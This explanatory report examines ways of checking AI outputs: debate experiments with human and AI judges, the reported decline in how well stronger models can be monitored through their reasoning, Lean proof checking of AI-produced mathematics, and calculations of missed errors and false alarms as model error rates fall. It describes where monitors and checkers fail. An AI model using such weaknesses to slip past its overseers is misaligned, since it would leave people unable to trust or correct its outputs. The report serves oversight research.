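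*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports better results with claims about COVID-19, on which many people already had strong opinions. People who followed a debate judged 70.1% of the claims correctly. AI judges told to adopt the profiles and beliefs of particular people scored 78.5%.

Carro and colleagues ran the largest recent experiment with human judges, recruiting 507 people. They chose ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well, such as mirror life, and arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false general belief about their topic. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides in turns of at most 100 words. Judges chose between two statements before and after reading the arguments.

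| What people had | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| One adviser, arguing for one answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| A debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| A debate, with a group vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvement after a debate was statistically significant, but the debate group happened to start well below 50%, so people who abandoned their first answer and guessed would also have become more accurate. The final 9-point gap between debate and a single adviser could be due to chance in groups of about 100. An accuracy of 57.6% corresponds to a d′ of about 0.27 by the forced-choice formula used for Shaw's judges, and the weighted vote corresponds to 0.56. The 0.27 is within the range for people judging false memories.

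Two other results are more encouraging. Judges who were more confident after a debate were right more often. In a pooled sample, accuracy was 61.3% overall but 74.0% for judgements made with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. People who judge lies show almost no such link, so debate may help judges recognise when they are right. Developers could then use the confident verdicts and send the rest to someone else. Voting also worked better than discussing the debate in groups, which barely changed people's accuracy (from 63.0% to 62.2%).

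AI judges gained less from debate. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Increasing the panel from three judges to seven didn't help significantly. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels of different models from 58.3% to 64.3%, while the accuracy of Claude-only panels fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. In the Claude-only panels, letting judges persuade each other worsened the problem of checkers missing the same errors, because a judge in the minority was more likely to give up a right answer than to adopt one.

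None of these experiments shows how well debate will work with much stronger models. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites a comparison of four kinds of oversight game. In that comparison, debate succeeded most often at a given gap in skill, but every method worked less well as the supervised system grew stronger. Checkers could also read a model's written reasoning, but this may become less useful. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, and OpenAI concluded in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

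### Proofs that software can check

In mathematics, software can do much of the reader's work. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, all produced by an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* gives the average effort per result as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. Mathematicians can't read new proofs nearly that fast.

About 45% of the 722 manuscripts OpenAI released came with code in Lean, a programming language in which people or models can write proofs that a computer checks step by step. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). None of the three had Lean code. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser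 and Grietzer (2026) counted another 14 proofs that needed repairs, which they call normal for research at this level.

A wrong sign is the kind of error that gets past human readers, because the line looks almost exactly as it should. A proof checker tests whether a step is valid, regardless of how closely it resembles a valid one, so it can catch a wrong sign as easily as a more obvious error.

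People still have to check that the code states the theorem the paper claims to prove. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem. It says that for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* at least 3,

*aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ*

This statement looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would reject any attempt to prove it. A mistake that made the theorem easier would be more dangerous, because Lean would accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

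The code can also omit the paper's main theorem entirely. This is true of around 38 of the 290 results with Lean code, and OpenAI never said that the code for these stated the main theorem. One paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. A reader who knew only that the paper came with checked code could easily think the software had confirmed the main result.

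For most theorems, an expert can compare the two statements quickly, but some statements depend on a lot of code. The AI company Axiom has produced a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest proofs in mathematics. Its statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the Xena post's author had not met anyone who had carefully checked the ones for the 26 exceptional groups. The strongest evidence that those definitions are right is that the proof works with them.

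Proof checking leaves people with less to read, but they still have to search for small errors in familiar-looking text. Proof checking also requires a claim that someone can state exactly. Mathematicians can do this for a theorem, and programmers for some properties of a program, but nobody has a formal definition of a good reply to a worried patient or of a summary that leaves out nothing important.

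### If models make fewer errors

Better models make fewer errors, so the share that people miss should matter less. To see how far this holds, suppose the error rate falls from 10% to 1%, while the checker still catches 44% of errors and rejects 10% of correct outputs.

| | 10% wrong | 1% wrong | 1% wrong, ten times the outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Errors caught | 44 | 4.4 | 44 |
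| Errors missed | 56 | 5.6 | 56 |
| False alarms | 90 | 99 | 990 |
| Share of passing outputs that are wrong | 6.5% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Share of flagged outputs that are wrong | 33% | 4% | 4% |

The reply is right for someone who relies on a single output, because the risk that an approved output is wrong falls from about 1 in 15 to 1 in 160. But people tend to use better models more, and with ten times as many outputs, the number of missed errors is back at 56.

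The checker also raises more false alarms for each error it catches when errors are rarer. The ratio rises from about two at a 10% error rate to more than 22 at 1%. If an expert has to review each flag at the 1% rate, they will nearly always find nothing wrong and may stop looking carefully.

Recchia and colleagues recommend comparing any method of oversight with simply accepting the model's answers. On plain accuracy, this checker loses at both error rates. Accepting everything gives the right verdict on 90% of outputs at the higher error rate and 99% at the lower one, while the checker manages 85% and 90%. Checking is still worthwhile if a missed error costs enough more than a false alarm. Let *p* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *h* the catch rate, *f* the false-alarm rate, and *C* the cost of a missed error divided by the cost of a false alarm. Ignoring the checker's time, checking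 pays when

*C* > (1 − *p*)*f* / (*ph*)

For human review to be worthwhile at a 10% error rate, a missed error has to do about twice as much harm as a false alarm. At a 1% error rate, it has to do more than 22 times as much. Missing a wrong drug dose is easily that harmful, unlike missing a poor restaurant recommendation.

The calculation also assumes, probably too optimistically, that the remaining errors are as easy to catch as before. If 80% of them are small, as they are after three rounds of checking, the catch rate drops to 34%. The checker then misses 66 errors in 10,000 outputs, which is more than with the worse model and 1,000 outputs. The catch rate may fall further because errors are rarer, as it did when distorted questions were rare in Bottoms and colleagues' experiments.

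Developers could mix known errors into the outputs that people check. At a 1% error rate, a checker has to go through 10,000 outputs to meet 100 natural errors, so planting errors is a much faster way to measure how many checkers miss. Planted errors might also keep checkers alert. But if they are larger than the errors the model still makes, the measured catch rate will be too high, so developers would need to plant errors that are just as small.
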